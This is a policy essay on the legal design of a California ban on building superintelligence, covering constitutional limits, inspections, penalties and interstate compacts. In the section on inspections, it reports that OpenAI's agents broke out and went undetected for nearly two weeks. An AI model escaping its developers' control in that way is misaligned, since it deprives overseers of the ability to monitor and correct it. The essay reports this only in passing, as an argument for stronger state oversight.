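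Recent rulings are somewhat encouraging for the state. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's restrictions on personalized social media feeds, finding that the companies had not shown a violation of their speech rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. xAI has appealed its early loss over California's training data disclosure law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defense. A ruling on appeal would bind federal trial judges in California, though a disclosure requirement raises different issues from a ban. xAI also makes a free speech claim against Minnesota's nudification ban, but the early rulings in that case were not based on that claim.

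The ban should expressly leave people free to publish papers, teach, and share ideas or code, and should punish only running a forbidden training or research process. The ban on release is the hardest part to defend, because a company or hobbyist who posts a model's weights online may claim to be publishing, and a rule that requires the state's permission to publish is usually unconstitutional. The capability test should not measure how persuasive a system is, because a state that bans a machine for changing people's minds appears to be regulating ideas, even if its real worry is manipulation.

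### Vagueness

A criminal law must tell people what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not tell which crimes qualified. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could reasonably object that nobody knows in advance whether a training run will produce a system that outperforms people in most domains.

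The companies' own promises would weaken this objection. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI said it would "halt further development", and Meta that it would "stop development", if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. A company that can recognize when to stop under its own policy will have trouble claiming that no law could describe that point. But a criminal statute can't rely on judgment the way an internal policy can.

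In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in rules for businesses than in rules for the public, and more in laws with civil penalties than in laws with criminal ones. It also tolerates more if a law punishes only knowing violations, or if a business can ask an agency what the law means.

California could use each of these. The commission would publish a list of domains with a passing score for each, and set itself a deadline for answering any company that asked whether a planned run was legal. Prison would apply only to people who knew they were building a forbidden system or who went ahead after the commission told them to stop. The commission should publish sample questions but keep the real tests secret, as examiners for professional licenses do, so that a company can't train a model to score just below the passing mark.

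### Federal contractors and national security

States may not regulate the federal government. If Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory in California, decided to build a superintelligence, the state could not stop it.

It is less clear whether a state could apply the ban to private companies with federal contracts. States can generally apply ordinary laws to them, such as taxes and building codes, if the laws do not single out the government or its contractors. But in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a company that ran detention centers for the immigration service challenged California's ban on private detention centers. A federal appeals court ruled against the ban because it would have given the state control over how the federal government detained people. An AI company hired by the Pentagon to build superintelligence would similarly argue that California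 was controlling national defense.

The state could reply, probably correctly, that an ordinary federal contract, such as one to supply chatbots to an agency, does not exempt a company from state law on its other projects. An exemption for any work the federal government has ordered would be too broad, because a president who wanted to defeat the ban could give every frontier developer a small contract. California should exempt federal contractors only to the extent that the Constitution or a federal statute requires.

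The president might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to prioritize its orders and protects them from penalties for complying. The act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them. The main question in a lawsuit would probably be whether the act lets the government order research that no one has yet completed.

The administration could also argue that a state ban interferes with foreign policy. In a September 2026 speech about staying ahead of China, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. A ban in the state with the most important laboratories would undercut that policy. Courts have sometimes struck down state laws for interfering with diplomacy, including the Massachusetts law on Burma. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court also rejected an Oregon inheritance rule that had led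 state judges to criticize communist governments.

A ban on development would treat American and foreign companies alike and would not require any state official to judge another country. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) also supports the state's position, because the Supreme Court held that a president could not make Texas obey an international court's judgment just by issuing a memorandum. A presidential speech about winning a race has even less legal force. California's drafters should leave China out of the findings and leave foreign agreements to the federal government. The ban would be more vulnerable if Congress passed a law putting the president in charge of the country's superintelligence program.

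### What the state could inspect

To enforce the ban, California would need to learn about a forbidden project before it was finished. The state could inspect offices and data centers within its borders and require companies to hand over computing bills, research logs and plans for future models. It could also ask utilities about unusual demand for electricity, though a large data center uses a lot of power whatever it is doing.

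In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a business must generally have a chance to object to a neutral decision maker before it has to give inspectors its records. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI is unlikely to qualify yet. The law should therefore provide for quick hearings, and for emergency warrants when a company might destroy evidence.

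Company reports alone would not be enough, because a company may not know that a dangerous event has happened. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out. The state would need inspectors with direct access to monitoring systems, at least at the largest developers.

Employees could be the best source of information about a secret project. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the federal bill. One, a Google DeepMind engineer, said a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". California could encourage such employees to report violations by paying them a share of any fine, as the federal Securities and Exchange Commission does at rates of 10 to 30 percent. At those rates, a worker whose tip led to a $365 million fine would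 receive at least $36.5 million, enough to make up for losing a career in the industry.

### How a company could leave

| What the company moves | What California could still enforce | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Its computers | Ban on development by staff in California; duty to hand over records | Physical inspection of the machines |
| Its head office | The same rules for staff who stay | Its courts' power to hear nearly any claim against the company |
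| Its research team | Ban on sales; ban on directing the work from California, if managers stay | Ban on development by researchers |
| Everything except sales | Ban on selling or using superintelligence in California | Nearly all control over development |

Moving only the computers out of state would be the cheapest way to try to evade the ban, but it would fail if the law worked as written. A researcher in San Francisco who started a forbidden training run on computers in Texas would still be developing superintelligence in California. The state could prove this from messages, login records and testimony, without seeing the machines.

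The location of a company's head office matters less than it seems. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Pennsylvania to require companies that do business there to accept lawsuits on any subject in its courts. California could pass a similar rule to cover companies that moved away but still do business in the state. But the power to hear a case doesn't include the power to apply California law to it, and a California judge could not use the ban to punish work done entirely in Nevada.

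California most needs to keep the research team. Many employees have homes, families and friends in the area, and California does not enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, so a researcher who refused to move to Nevada could take another job nearby. But a company would not have to move everyone. A few dozen people with enough computing power and automated research agents might be able to do the forbidden work, and that number should fall as AI does more of the research.

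A company could also put its superintelligence project in a separate Nevada subsidiary and keep its ordinary business in San Francisco. The rule against directing development from California would apply if executives in San Francisco chose the experiments or approved each stage. It would be much harder to apply if they only provided money and asked for results. The law could treat knowingly funding a forbidden project as directing it, though companies would challenge that as an attempt to regulate activity in Nevada.

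Controlling access to its customers gives California little power over development, because a company may care more about building a superintelligence than about selling it to Californians. The state could refuse to buy any product from a company developing superintelligence elsewhere, or bar its pension funds from investing in such a company, but the record of such boycotts is discouraging. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* cites a study of Texas, which barred its public funds from investing with 348 firms and funds over environmental and social policies. The banned funds suffered few consequences, if any.

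### Fines, prison and injunctions

New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would allow fines of $1 million a day for a first violation. Over a year that comes to $365 million. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. The fine would be about 0.4 percent of that:

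$1 million × 365 ÷ $100 billion = 0.365 percent

If the two companies each paid the fine, the total would be about 0.7 percent. A company that expected superintelligence to add $100 billion to its value could pay $1 million a day for 274 years before the fines exceeded that gain.

| Fine | Yearly cost with $100 billion in revenue | Yearly cost with no revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $365 million | $365 million |
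| 5 percent of worldwide revenue | $5 billion | Nothing |
| 20 percent of worldwide revenue | $20 billion | Nothing |
| 20 percent of California revenue, if that is a tenth of the total | $2 billion | Nothing |

California could set the penalty at the largest of three amounts: a share of the company's revenue, a daily amount, or several times what the company had spent on the forbidden project. The penalty would then reach startups as well as established companies. Even if a startup had raised billions of dollars and had nothing to sell, the third amount would apply to it.

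The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) confirmed that this applies to states. Courts ask whether a fine is grossly disproportionate to the offense. Knowingly risking millions of lives would justify an enormous fine, but missing a deadline for records would not, so the law should set separate maximums for serious and minor violations. A company would also object that a fine based on worldwide revenue punishes it for its business in other states. California could answer that it used revenue only to measure what the company could afford.

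Prison would affect the people who make decisions, because a company cannot serve a sentence for its chief executive. State charges have an advantage over federal ones because the president can pardon federal crimes but not state crimes. The disadvantage of criminal charges is that prosecutors would have to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the system met the definition, or was meant to, and that the defendant knew it. If an executive did all the work in Nevada, California could not insist on extradition, because the Constitution only requires states to return people who fled the state where they committed the crime.

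Fines and prison would not help much after somebody had built an uncontrollable system, but an injunction could stop the work first. A judge needs less proof than a criminal jury and can act within days, then impose growing fines or jail on anyone who disobeys. The most enforceable version of the ban would therefore rely on injunctions against clear violations, such as exceeding the cap on automated research, and reserve prison for people who hid a project or defied a court. The law should also let residents or employees sue, in case an attorney general was unwilling to take the industry to court.

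### Acting with other states

California could reduce the incentive to leave by having its ban take effect only when other states, perhaps New York, Washington and Texas, passed similar bans. Washington is home to Microsoft and Amazon, and Texas has many large data centers.

In 2013 Connecticut passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. It would take effect only after four other states, including a neighbor, had passed similar laws, and only if the northeastern states involved had a combined population above 20 million. Those conditions were never met. Vermont acted without waiting for other states, and in 2016 Congress overrode the state labeling laws.

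Waiting for other states would protect California's economy but would let a single state block the ban. Texas would have a reason to refuse, because it could attract companies from states that joined. A better design would impose some duties immediately, such as keeping records and capping automated research, and delay only the full ban until enough states had joined. California could define "enough" by the share of frontier researchers or computing power in those states, so that no particular state had a veto.

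The politics may be less partisan than they look. Axios reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose data centers. Texas and California would need much broader agreement than that to pass the same ban.

States could go further and sign an interstate compact, a binding agreement with shared inspectors and a joint commission. The Constitution requires Congress's consent for agreements between states, but the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) that this applies only to agreements that increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. States would probably not need consent to pass matching laws and exchange information, but they might well need it to create a joint commission with power to shut down AI projects across several states.

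If Congress consented to the compact, companies could hardly claim that the ban interfered with Congress's power over interstate commerce, because the Supreme Court held in *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981) that congressional consent can turn a compact into federal law. But the president can normally veto such consent, and Trump would very likely do so.

A compact should also state how a member may leave. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court let New Jersey leave a compact on policing the port because the text did not address withdrawal. If a state could leave a superintelligence compact without notice, companies would lobby whichever member seemed most likely to do so. A notice period of two or three years would give the remaining states time to respond, although a company might be able to build a superintelligence in less time.
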